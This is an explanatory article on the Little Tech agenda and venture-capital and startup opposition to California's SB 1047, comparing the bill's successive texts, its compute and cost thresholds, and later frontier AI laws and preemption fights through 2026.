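# The Little Tech agenda and startup-based opposition to frontier AI bills

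## The bills, the investors and the terms of the dispute

The Little Tech agenda is a political programme that the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched in July 2024. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, the firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), gave the name Little Tech to technology startups, as opposed to the large established companies of Big Tech, and declared bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. They promised to support politicians who side with startups and oppose those who do not, whatever their party. Most of their complaints were not about AI. They objected to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, the blocking of acquisitions, defence purchasing that favours incumbents and the treatment of blockchain companies. Their list of complaints has one line on AI and does not mention the Californian bill SB 1047, which the firm was already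 fighting.

The Little Tech argument entered the debate over AI law with California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* explains that the bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties or attack public infrastructure. Andreessen Horowitz warned in an open letter of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small business. Y Combinator, which funds very young startups, circulated its own letter. Wiener replied that the bill concerned only models that cost more than $100 million to train, as Goldman (2024) reports in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. The investors were thus opposing a bill about the largest models on the grounds that it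 would hurt small companies. Over the next two years, much the same argument appeared in other states and in Congress.

The Little Tech agenda rests on a theory of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Andreessen and Horowitz describe a cycle in which a startup becomes dominant and then uses its political weight to obtain rules that no newcomer can afford to follow. The conduct of the big AI companies only partly fits this theory, which predicts that they would welcome safety laws. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for AI regulation in May 2023, and Goldman notes that this made many people suspicious. But Google and Meta both wrote to Californian lawmakers to oppose SB 1047.

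### Four ways a startup can relate to a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Legislators need a more precise definition, and they usually base it on the computing power used in training, the process that sets a model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output). The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the usual legal threshold is 10^26 FLOPs in total. SB 1047 combined a computing threshold with the $100 million cost figure, and it used the term "covered model" for a model large enough to bring its developer under the bill.

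A startup that wants to sell lawyers a tool for reviewing contracts could train a frontier model from scratch. It would have to rent or buy many thousands of specialised chips, run them for months and pay researchers who know how to do it. The startup would then be a frontier developer itself, but the cost would be far beyond what most young companies can afford.

It could instead fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further, here on a collection of annotated contracts. Fine-tuning usually costs a tiny fraction of the original training because the model already handles language and only needs to adapt. SB 1047 called a copy or modified version of a covered model, including a fine-tuned one, a "covered model derivative".

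The startup could instead download an open-weight model, one whose developer lets others copy and modify the trained parameters, and run it unchanged on its own or rented machines. Participants in this debate mostly call such models "open source", although strict definitions of the term require more than the parameters. According to The Markup, startups widely use free software of this kind to hold down costs and as a base for new tools. Meta's open-weight model Llama had more than 300 million downloads by the summer of 2024.

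The simplest option is to pay a developer for access to its model. The startup's software sends each contract to a company such as OpenAI, which runs the model on its own servers, returns the answer and charges by volume. The developer keeps the model's parameters. Investors dismissively call a product that adds little to the underlying model a "ChatGPT wrapper". *Y Combinator Startups Land Checks, Gather Hype* (Renbarger, 2026) found fewer such companies in Y Combinator's winter 2026 batch than a couple of years before, and more that built AI infrastructure for businesses or tools for law and finance.

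A rule on training at frontier scale applies to whoever does that training. The contract startup doesn't have to test a model or publish a safety plan if it only pays OpenAI for answers, or if it downloads Llama and runs it unchanged. Fine-tuning is harder to handle because it is a form of training, and a badly drafted law could make the startup responsible for the whole model after a small change. A careful law can prevent this by stating how much further training makes a company that modifies a model count as a developer.

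The rule could still affect the other three activities even if it does not apply to them directly. A developer that fears liability might stop releasing open-weight models, as Meta argued, or might raise the price of access to cover its costs. These harms would come through the supply of models, and showing them takes different evidence from showing that a startup must itself comply. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, pointed out to Goldman that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers, as well as companies, may train models of the size SB 1047 covered.

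### Laws on building models and laws on using them

SB 1047's successors on frontier development are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of 2025, which centre on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. These measures regulate the developer, the firm that builds the model. Several laws and bills since 2025 also set a revenue threshold, placing their heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

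According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Utah's failed HB 286 would have applied to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Those that also earned at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan as well if they ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. Safety incidents would have had to be reported to a state office within 15 days. The bill would not have covered a contract startup unless the startup trained a frontier model.

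Colorado's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, covered the use of AI in decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat, regardless of the computing power involved. It placed duties on developers and on deployers, the firms that use an AI system in a product or decision. Such a law could cover a ten-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants, as well as its customers, even if the company has never trained a model and pays OpenAI for every answer.

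So the complaint that small firms cannot afford to comply may be reasonable about Colorado's law but have no direct bearing on SB 53. Speakers nevertheless extend it from one kind of law to the other, often using the word "patchwork", the opponents' term for differing state AI laws that a firm must follow at the same time. In a recent example reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group of technology companies, argued in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules weigh most on smaller businesses. He pointed to a conflict between laws that require websites to verify users' ages and laws that restrict collection of the data needed to do it. That conflict may well be a real burden, but a frontier law does not create it.

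The same association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count covers state AI bills of all kinds, and very few of those enacted that year dealt with frontier AI development. SB 53 and RAISE were the prominent ones.

### How the two investors earn money from startups

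A venture capital firm buys shares in young private companies, mostly with money from outside investors. These investors, usually institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, commit money to a fund for years, and the firm chooses the companies. Andreessen Horowitz earns a management fee, a percentage of the assets it manages, whether or not those companies do well. It also takes a share of the profits, called carried interest, when a fund sells its holdings at a gain, typically after a company goes public or a larger one buys it. Many startups fail, so a fund's returns depend heavily on the few that become very large.

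The word "little" does not describe all the companies Andreessen Horowitz backs. In 2024 the firm called itself "stage agnostic", investing in everything from new companies to established ones, and had $42 billion under management. By January 2026 it managed more than $90 billion. It had just raised another $15 billion, nearly half of it for its fund for more mature startups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Andreessen Horowitz's massive funding round signals a shift* (2026). That fund's holdings include the defence company Anduril and the software maker Databricks. In August, George and Raghuram (2026) announced in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* that the firm's latest growth fund had reached $8.5 billion, and cited Databricks and SpaceX as examples of companies that had kept growing by changing what they do.

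Andreessen and Horowitz define Little Tech only by contrast with incumbents, with no upper limit on revenue, staff or age. A claim about "startups" may therefore refer to a ten-person company that subscribes to someone else's model or to a company worth many billions that could consider training its own, and a frontier law would affect the two differently.

Y Combinator invests earlier and in smaller amounts. It is an accelerator, which admits startups in batches, coaches the founders for a few months and then presents them to investors at a "demo day". It offers every company the same $500,000 deal. The first $125,000 buys a fixed 7 percent of the shares, which values the company at about $1.8 million. The other $375,000 is an advance payment for shares, priced when the startup raises money from other investors, on terms as good as the best those investors get. If those terms value the company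 at $10 million, the advance buys roughly another 3.75 percent.

Y Combinator's initial investment is one two-hundredth of the $100 million threshold in SB 1047. Successful startups later raise much more, so the ratio describes only their first months, but it roughly indicates how far a typical new startup in a batch is from training a covered model. Y Combinator profits if some of these companies become valuable, so anything that makes them more expensive to run or harder to sell hurts it, and cheap access to good models helps it.

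### From SB 1047 to the end of 2026

- **February 2024:** Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- **May 2024:** The California Senate passes SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. Colorado enacts its AI Act.
- **July 2024:** Andreessen and Horowitz publish their agenda.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
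- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** President Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act.
- **May 2026:** Colorado replaces its AI Act with a law built around notices to the people affected.
- **July 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduce the FRONTIER Act in Congress.
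- **November–December 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress, and Trahan reworks the FRONTIER Act to preserve stronger state laws.

From 2025 on, much of this history concerns preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a House draft of June 2026 that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the act covers developers above 10^26 operations and would stop states from adding duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave state rules for deployers and users in place. In November Trahan proposed replacing this with floor preemption, a federal minimum that displaces weaker state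 laws but leaves more protective ones in force. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, and she may go ahead without him.

### Truth, motive and effect

The dispute involves three separate questions: whether the claim about startups was true, who made it and why, and what it changed. People often answer one of these with material that belongs to another. When a list circulated of SB 1047 supporters with ties to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with the danger of human extinction from AI, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, wrote "EA just doing EA things." Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed the bill, said that venture capitalists would probably oppose it "irrespective of its content". Goldman quotes both. Even if either man was right about his opponents, his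 remark doesn't establish whether any startup had to comply with SB 1047.

Whether a bill would harm startups depends on its wording, the cost of training and how firms of different sizes have fared under comparable rules. The evidence about investors' motives lies in their investments, political spending and alliances. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has joined other investors in backing a $100 million political network on AI regulation, the Los Angeles Times reports. An investor with money in hundreds of startups has good reason to exaggerate their troubles but is also well placed to know about them.

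Effect is the hardest of the three to establish, because a bill that fails after a campaign may have failed for other reasons. Utah's HB 286 kept its heaviest duties for companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so the usual objection on behalf of small firms had little basis. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there that it was "unfixable".

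## What the investors and startup groups said about SB 1047

Investors and startup groups argued against SB 1047 between June and September 2024, as the bill went through the California Assembly and on to the governor. On 19 June, Andreessen Horowitz published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), an interview with Anjney Midha, one of its general partners. Midha called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation" and said that founders and investors felt "blindsided". He wanted "zero liability at the model layer", so that the law would punish people who misuse models rather than the companies that build them.

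Y Combinator followed on 21 June with a letter to the chairs of two Assembly committees. More than 140 founders of AI startups signed it, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said the letter had "bubbled up" from founders in under 48 hours and was the voice of Little Tech in California. Andreessen and Horowitz published their Little Tech agenda two weeks later.

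ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* describes four objections from the founders. They did not want developers to answer for other people's misuse of their models. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes them as writing that responsibility should rest "with those who abuse these tools". They also thought that a fixed computing threshold would soon look arbitrary, and that a compulsory "kill switch" for shutting models down could amount to a ban on open-source development. Finally, they complained that the bill's terms were so vague that judges could read them however they liked.

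Andreessen Horowitz also set up a campaign website called Stop SB 1047, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes the site's warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development".

Wiener replied to both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024; a16z is Andreessen Horowitz). He wrote that he had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and that Y Combinator was among the first organisations he had asked for comments. If he was right, Y Combinator at least had plenty of notice. He also wrote that he was still waiting for a detailed proposal from either firm, and that he had already amended the bill to exclude startups, including by adding the $100 million condition.

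The Little Tech Agenda came out four days later. Andreessen Horowitz did not reply directly to Wiener until 2 August, in a long letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. In it, the firm disputed Wiener's reading of the bill point by point and argued that SB 1047 violated the US Constitution by burdening commerce between states (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

Two more letters followed on 6 August. Engine (2024), a non-profit that speaks for startups on technology policy, wrote to Wiener, and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024), the trade body of American venture capital firms, wrote to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. NVCA's warning of "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation" appears word for word in a coalition letter that the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) had released in June. NVCA also seems to have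 argued against an old draft. It criticized a duty to rule out any "hazardous capability", but four days earlier Andreessen Horowitz had quoted a milder text that required "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

After that the opponents turned to Newsom. Engine joined NetChoice, the R Street Institute and others in signing a request for a veto on 28 August (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). NVCA (2024) sent its own request on 12 September, a short, general letter predicting that investment would move to other technology centres. An *Open Letter* to the governor, still gathering signatures in mid-September, warned that the bill would stifle open-source AI and discourage small businesses. NVCA had used borrowed wording in August, which suggests that the number of letters is a poor guide to how many people had studied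 the bill themselves.

### The argument of the Little Tech Agenda

The Agenda begins by arguing that American power rests on technology, the economy and the armed forces, and that technology strengthens the other two. Andreessen and Horowitz say new technology comes mainly from startups, with examples from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla. But startups have to compete with incumbents that have more money and customers, and that may have captured their regulators. Andreessen and Horowitz blame regulatory capture for stagnation, citing slow productivity growth and the high price of housing, health care and education.

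The firm also argues that policy gradually turns against startups because big companies lobby the government, while startups as an industry "do not show up in Washington D.C." to the same degree. It therefore promises to fight for startups with all its resources.

Startups plausibly lobby less than large companies do. The claim about productivity is much weaker, since economists still argue about why growth slowed after the 1970s, and Andreessen and Horowitz offer no evidence that regulatory capture was the main cause. They also assume that investors want what startups need, but those interests could conflict when a startup is sold. Andreessen and Horowitz object to regulators who stop big companies from buying startups. Such a sale pays the startup's investors, but it can also rid the buyer of a competitor.

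The Agenda's only complaint about AI is that regulatory agencies were about to treat it as harshly as they had treated blockchain. SB 1047 was a bill before a state legislature, not an agency action. The Agenda also describes the firm's hopes for AI in automated factories and weapons. None of these passages discusses safety testing or state law, so claims about SB 1047 have to come from the letters and interviews.

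### Five claims about the bill

The opponents made five main claims about how SB 1047 would hurt startups:

1. It would cover startups as soon as it took effect.
2. It would cover more of them as the technology advanced.
3. It would reach companies that modify someone else's model.
4. It would discourage developers from releasing the open-weight models on which startups build.
5. It would expose founders to prison and drive companies out of California.

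Andreessen Horowitz and Engine disagreed about whether the bill covered startups in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" and wrote that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" spend more than that on training. As evidence, it pointed to startups, several of them its own investments, that had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But that money can pay for several models, and the threshold applied to the cost of training one. More oddly, the firm cited a news story about OpenAI, which stood to lose $5 billion that year, to show that startups have little money left for lawyers.

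Engine, which works with thousands of startups, granted that Wiener had "accurately noted" that only "a very small handful" of developers would have to comply if the bill were already in force.

The other opponents were less specific. NVCA wrote that compliance is a heavy burden on small teams but did not explain which small teams would have to comply. Y Combinator suggested that courts might extend the bill to "pedestrian software", and Wiener replied that the bill applied only to models that passed both thresholds, 10^26 FLOPs and $100 million. Midha complained that nobody had defined which costs counted toward the $100 million. It might include data, salaries, earlier training runs or the cost of a base model trained by someone else, and small teams would have to work this out themselves.

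Engine's position was closer to Andreessen Horowitz's on whether the bill would cover more models and companies over time. The investment firm counted three models that had used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, up from none sixteen months earlier, and noted that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. That figure was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning a covered model; the threshold for training one from scratch was 10^26. The firm compared the bill to the 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which would apply to today's smartphones. Engine pointed to the falling price of computing. Both also distrusted the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that could have changed the computing threshold from 2027. Engine thought officials might lower it over time to include more companies, much as the federal income tax came to cover more people.

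In August, Andreessen Horowitz argued that a startup that changed a covered model "in any way" would have legal duties under SB 1047, because the bill's definition of a covered model derivative set no minimum cost or computing power. Wiener said a company fine-tuning a model would face obligations only if it used "massive amounts of compute".

In June, Midha had objected that the original developer would be liable when someone else modified its model and did harm. He compared this to holding carmakers liable for accidents in cars that drivers had altered. The liability would fall on a company such as Meta, and it would affect startups only if Meta responded by withholding its models.

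Engine warned that the bill would leave fewer open models available. Andreessen Horowitz said the bill contained no benefits for open models, only an advisory committee whose guidelines could become extra duties. It also warned that startups might suddenly lose access to a model if the state's attorney general ordered its developer to shut it down. Wiener answered that the shutdown rule applied only to models in the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". The firm replied that the text made this exception for derivatives but not for covered models themselves.

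Engine also argued that the bill would hurt startups even if it covered none of them. Developers would have to certify a model's safety before training it, when they could not yet test it, and would face steep penalties over that certification. Engine said this would keep some companies out of model development. Startups that pay for access to models would then have fewer suppliers competing for their business, and would probably get worse models or higher prices.

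Midha went further and called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", because large companies have the lawyers and lobbyists to shape its definitions. Wiener told Tech Brew (2024) that if the bill were regulatory capture, Meta and Google would not be opposing it. Andreessen Horowitz's August letter lends some support to Wiener's point. The firm cited opposition from "nearly every major developer and investor" as a sign that the bill was bad, but also argued that it would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech". A rule can cost large companies money and still hurt their smaller rivals more, though that is not capture as the Agenda describes it.

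Midha, Engine and NVCA wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful or high-risk uses of AI instead of the models. Colorado had done roughly that in May. Engine also supported one part of Wiener's bill, a public computing service called CalCompute, but wanted California to pursue it through other legislation.

### Could founders have gone to prison?

The claim that SB 1047 could send developers to prison was based on its certification requirement. As it stood in June and July, the bill would have required developers of covered models to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied with its safety standards. Y Combinator concluded that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Midha said that no rational founder would risk "jail time". The introduction to his interview had described the offence more accurately, as misrepresenting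 a model's capabilities to the state.

Wiener called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false". He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, as on a tax return, so a developer who makes a wrong prediction in good faith has not committed it. But he overstated his case when he told Politico, "This is not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison," because a developer who deliberately lied to the state could have gone to prison.

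Andreessen Horowitz conceded in August that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. But it argued that the precise standard in California is "willfulness", meaning a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts in question. Company officers would have to describe under oath the size of the harms their model might reasonably cause and the risk that their precautions would fail. These are matters of judgement, and the firm thought an officer might be prosecuted for leaving out a dire but remote possibility.

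This does not make Y Combinator's claim correct. Even on the firm's account, an officer must know the relevant facts, and someone who failed to anticipate a misuse did not know about it. A prosecutor might conceivably charge an officer who knew of a serious danger and left it out of the certificate, but that is close to the kind of lie the provision was meant to punish. The firm had a better point that nervous officers would hire lawyers, who would tell them to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates expensive and uninformative. But that complaint is about cost, and it concerns only companies that have to file a certificate.

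Wiener had quoted and challenged a line in Midha's interview that said the bill would impose criminal liability "on model developers". In its August letter, the firm also defended a broader claim, that the bill would impose this liability "on startups and their founders", which assumes that startups would be training covered models.

On 6 August, NVCA listed "potential imprisonment" among its objections. Wiener removed that issue in mid-August by replacing the perjury penalty with civil penalties. NVCA did not mention prison when it requested a veto in September.

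### Would companies have left California?

Y Combinator wrote that companies outside California would be "free from this burden", which would create "a massive incentive" to move. Midha thought most startups would have to relocate. Wiener replied that the bill, like California's privacy law, would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. A developer could avoid the bill only by giving up the Californian market.

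Andreessen Horowitz could find no such rule in the text. According to its letter, the bill did not require a developer to have any connection to California (a legal "nexus"), such as doing business there or dealing with Californians. Courts presume that a state's laws do not apply outside its borders, so the firm concluded that developers could avoid the bill by leaving the state. Wiener had not cited a clause in his letter to support his reading.

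This criticism of the drafting is fair, but it does not show that moving out of California would have worked. The bill placed some duties on developers before training and others before release. A company that trained its model in Texas might have escaped the training duties, but a court could have held it to the release duties if it offered the model to Californians. One sentence about doing business in the state would have removed most of the doubt, and Andreessen Horowitz did not propose one.

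Neither side had much evidence about what companies would do. Andreessen Horowitz noted that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs, and that Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had moved their headquarters to Texas, but none of this had to do with AI law. By NVCA's own count, more than 850 AI startups in California raised $31 billion between January and early August 2024, which suggests that AI companies were content to be there despite the state's reputation for regulation.

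Wiener told founders at Y Combinator in July that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had also predicted an exodus, which "did not happen", The Markup reported. But a law on personal data is only loosely comparable to one on training AI models.

Zoe Lofgren, a Californian Democrat in Congress who opposed the bill, warned in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that developers might move or "simply not release models in California". She cited a closer precedent, Meta's recent decision to withhold an advanced model from Europe because of European rules. Andreessen Horowitz used the same example. But Meta was deciding where to offer a product, and a company withholds a product from a place because the law there applies wherever the company has its headquarters. The example fits Wiener's reading of the bill better than Andreessen Horowitz's. If Wiener was right about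 the bill's reach, the risk for a Californian startup was that a developer would stop offering it a model, and moving the developer's headquarters to Texas would not have changed that.

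## Which firms the text of SB 1047 covered

Which firms SB 1047 covered depends on the version of the bill, because its text changed substantially between February and August 2024. The California Legislature printed ten amended versions, the first on 20 March and the last on 22 August. Every version placed its main duties on the "developer" of a "covered model", and none defined coverage by a company's name, size or revenue. Those duties applied to a startup only if it counted as a developer and its model counted as covered. The changes that mattered most to startups came on 5 June, on 20 June and in August.

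### The text introduced in February

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which Wiener introduced on 7 February, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs, regardless of cost. It also covered any model likely to perform about as well on the usual benchmarks, including one that fell short on a particular benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability".

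The bill's clauses on similar performance could have extended it to small companies, because developers learn over time to get the same performance from less computing power. Within some years, a model as good as the largest of 2024 might cost a startup only a few million dollars to train, and the bill would still have covered it.

SB 1047 defined a "developer" as a person who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model. It excluded several groups, including end users and "an application developer using sourced models", which presumably meant a company that builds its product on someone else's model.

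The bill required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on infrastructure. A developer that could make the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol, test the model after training and add safeguards before release. It also had to certify its compliance every year to the proposed Frontier Model Division.

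A startup some way behind the leading companies could make the determination more easily, by showing that its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than another model that already had a determination.

The state's attorney general would enforce the bill in court. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

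Most of the duties did not apply to a "derivative model", meaning any copy of an existing model, regardless of how much further training it had received. But two smaller duties had no such exception: reporting safety incidents within 72 hours and publishing a price list for commercial access. A startup that fine-tuned a covered model might have had to do both, unless it counted as an application developer, a term the bill did not define.

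### The amendments of June

The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) no longer included the clauses on similar performance. It now covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOPs and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Wiener had therefore removed the main risk to small developers two weeks before Andreessen Horowitz published its interview with Midha and Y Combinator sent its letter.

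Under the same version, a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original no longer counted as a derivative. The text left unclear whether the original training would then count towards the thresholds of 10^26 FLOPs and $100 million.

The next version, dated 20 June, settled that point and changed much else. At a hearing two days earlier, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had set out its own amendments in *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. These replaced the 25 percent threshold with a fixed one, under which fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOPs produced a new covered model, regardless of cost.

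The committee also narrowed the definition of a developer to "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", either by training one from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing one above the new threshold. It thought the old exclusions left loopholes. The February text had excluded a "computing cluster", and the committee wondered whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying the cluster on which it trained its next model. The committee removed the exclusion for application developers too. These companies no longer needed it because they did not perform the initial training of a covered model, though its removal might have alarmed a founder comparing the two versions.

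Some changes made the bill stricter for smaller developers. The committee removed the safety determination, by then called the "limited duty exemption", so a startup that trained a covered model could no longer avoid most of the duties by pointing to a stronger model that someone else had judged safe. From 2028, developers would also need a certificate from an accredited auditor before release.

From 2027, the Frontier Model Division could change both computing thresholds but not the $100 million figure. Further amendments followed on 3 July, and on 19 July the law firm Orrick (2024) quoted the same two tests for training a covered model.

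### The text that reached the governor

The final text, which both houses of the California Legislature had passed by 29 August, added a cost condition to the fine-tuning test. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would count as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOPs and that computing cost more than $10 million. Starting in 2027, the Government Operations Agency, a state body, would take over the power to change the computing thresholds, but it could adjust the bill's two dollar figures only for inflation.

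A developer still had to write a safety and security protocol before training, and now had to publish it with trade secrets removed. It had to test the model before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, keep the results and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for the disasters it listed. A senior officer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance each year. From 2026, an outside auditor had to check the developer's work annually, but the auditor's approval was no longer a condition of release. The general standard changed from "reasonable assurance" in the June text to "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American negligence law.

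The attorney general remained the enforcer but could now seek penalties of 10 or 30 percent of the cost of the computing power only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations by developers, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction and other relief.

Between June and the end of August, legislators removed a clause that would have helped startups paying per use for another company's model. The clause required developers that sold access to a covered model to publish uniform prices, and barred them from acting anticompetitively when setting prices or granting access.

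The bill placed duties on some businesses that were not developers. Anyone operating a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second had to identify customers who used enough of it to train a covered model. A cluster that just met this threshold would take about twelve days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, so a young company renting out a few racks of chips would not have met it. A developer's contractors could not stop their employees from reporting violations or punish them for doing so. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly wrote in his *Guide to SB 1047* that only some whistleblower protections applied to a company that was below both dollar thresholds and did not run such a cluster.

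### Does modifying a model make a company a developer?

Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter dated 2 August, claims that anyone who "modifies it in any way will be subject to the law". The firm was working from the July text and read one of its definitions correctly. A covered model derivative included a copy of a covered model with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning", such as access to new tools or data, and the definition set no minimum size for these modifications.

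But that definition imposed no duties. The safety duties fell on developers, and from 20 June a company that modified a model counted as a developer only if it fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOPs. The claim fails without the definition of a developer, which the letter does not discuss.

If a startup that sells lawyers a contract-review tool downloaded a covered open-weight model and connected it to a database of court decisions, it would have a covered model derivative. It would not be a developer under SB 1047, because it had neither trained the model nor fine-tuned it at the required scale. The developer would be the company that trained the original. Before releasing the model, the bill required that company to consider what others might turn it into and to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from both the model and its derivatives. The company's duties to report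 incidents and to be able to shut models down applied to derivatives only if it controlled them.

The Assembly committee's reason for extending the duties to derivatives also counts against Andreessen Horowitz's reading. The 5 June text exempted derivatives from most duties and did not require someone other than the original developer to make them. As the committee pointed out, a developer could train a model, copy it to different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. The committee made developers responsible for covered models and their derivatives to stop the original developer from escaping the bill in this way.

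The enrolled version also would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A large developer could not have used its terms of service to make a startup customer pay for the developer's own failure to test.

At the time of Andreessen Horowitz's letter, there may have been no covered model for a startup to modify. Wiener had written a month earlier that no publicly released model had used 10^26 FLOPs, and the firm named none that had. Fine-tuning Llama, for example, would have had no consequences under the bill.

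Andreessen Horowitz was right, however, that the bill, in its July text, applied to fine-tuning regardless of cost. The firm was replying to a letter in which Wiener wrote that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, though the letter also mentioned large-scale fine-tuning. The committee had made Wiener's mistake too, writing that the requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train" while proposing a fine-tuning test with no cost condition.

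That omission could have mattered from 2027, when the Frontier Model Division would have been able to change the fine-tuning threshold. There were reasons to lower it. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety after someone else had fine-tuned it with almost a third of the original computing power. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee estimated that this is about 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), compared with a reported 13 trillion used to train GPT-4.

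A regulator that took those figures seriously might have set the threshold so low that small companies fine-tuning covered models would have become developers. Andreessen Horowitz overstated the problem when it warned that nothing constrained the Division's discretion, since the committee's text directed the Division to follow the scientific literature and target the models with the greatest risk. But the $10 million condition added in August protected small companies more reliably than either instruction.

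The August amendment also changed the definition of a derivative so that a copy fine-tuned below the computing threshold counted only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, including cheap efforts to remove a model's safeguards, unless someone also combined the copy with other software. The gap may not have mattered much in practice, because the original developer still had to plan for unsafe modifications. But the change made the claim about modifying a model "in any way" even less accurate for the final bill than for the July text.

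### Five invented firms

To see how the versions differed in practice, suppose that 10^26 FLOPs cost exactly $100 million. This is a round figure for illustration and not an estimate of the market price. Suppose also that the firms that fine-tune a model start from a covered model, since otherwise the fine-tuning test would not apply to them at all. The firms are:

- an app company that pays a developer for access to its model;
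- a seed-stage startup that spends $200,000 on fine-tuning an open-weight model;
- a larger firm that spends $12 million on fine-tuning;
- a startup that trains a $150 million model from scratch;
- a university laboratory that trains its own models for $2 million each.

| Firm | 7 February | 5 June | 20 June and July | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App company | No duties | No duties | No duties | No duties |
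| $200,000 fine-tuning | Unclear: perhaps incident reports and a price list | No safety duties | No duties | No duties |
| $12 million fine-tuning | Unclear, as above | No safety duties | No duties unless computing became cheaper or the state lowered the threshold | No duties unless computing became cheaper or the state lowered the threshold |
| $150 million model | Covered, with a possible exemption | Covered, with a possible exemption | Covered | Covered |
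| University laboratory | No duties unless its model matched the largest models of 2024 | No duties | No duties | No duties |

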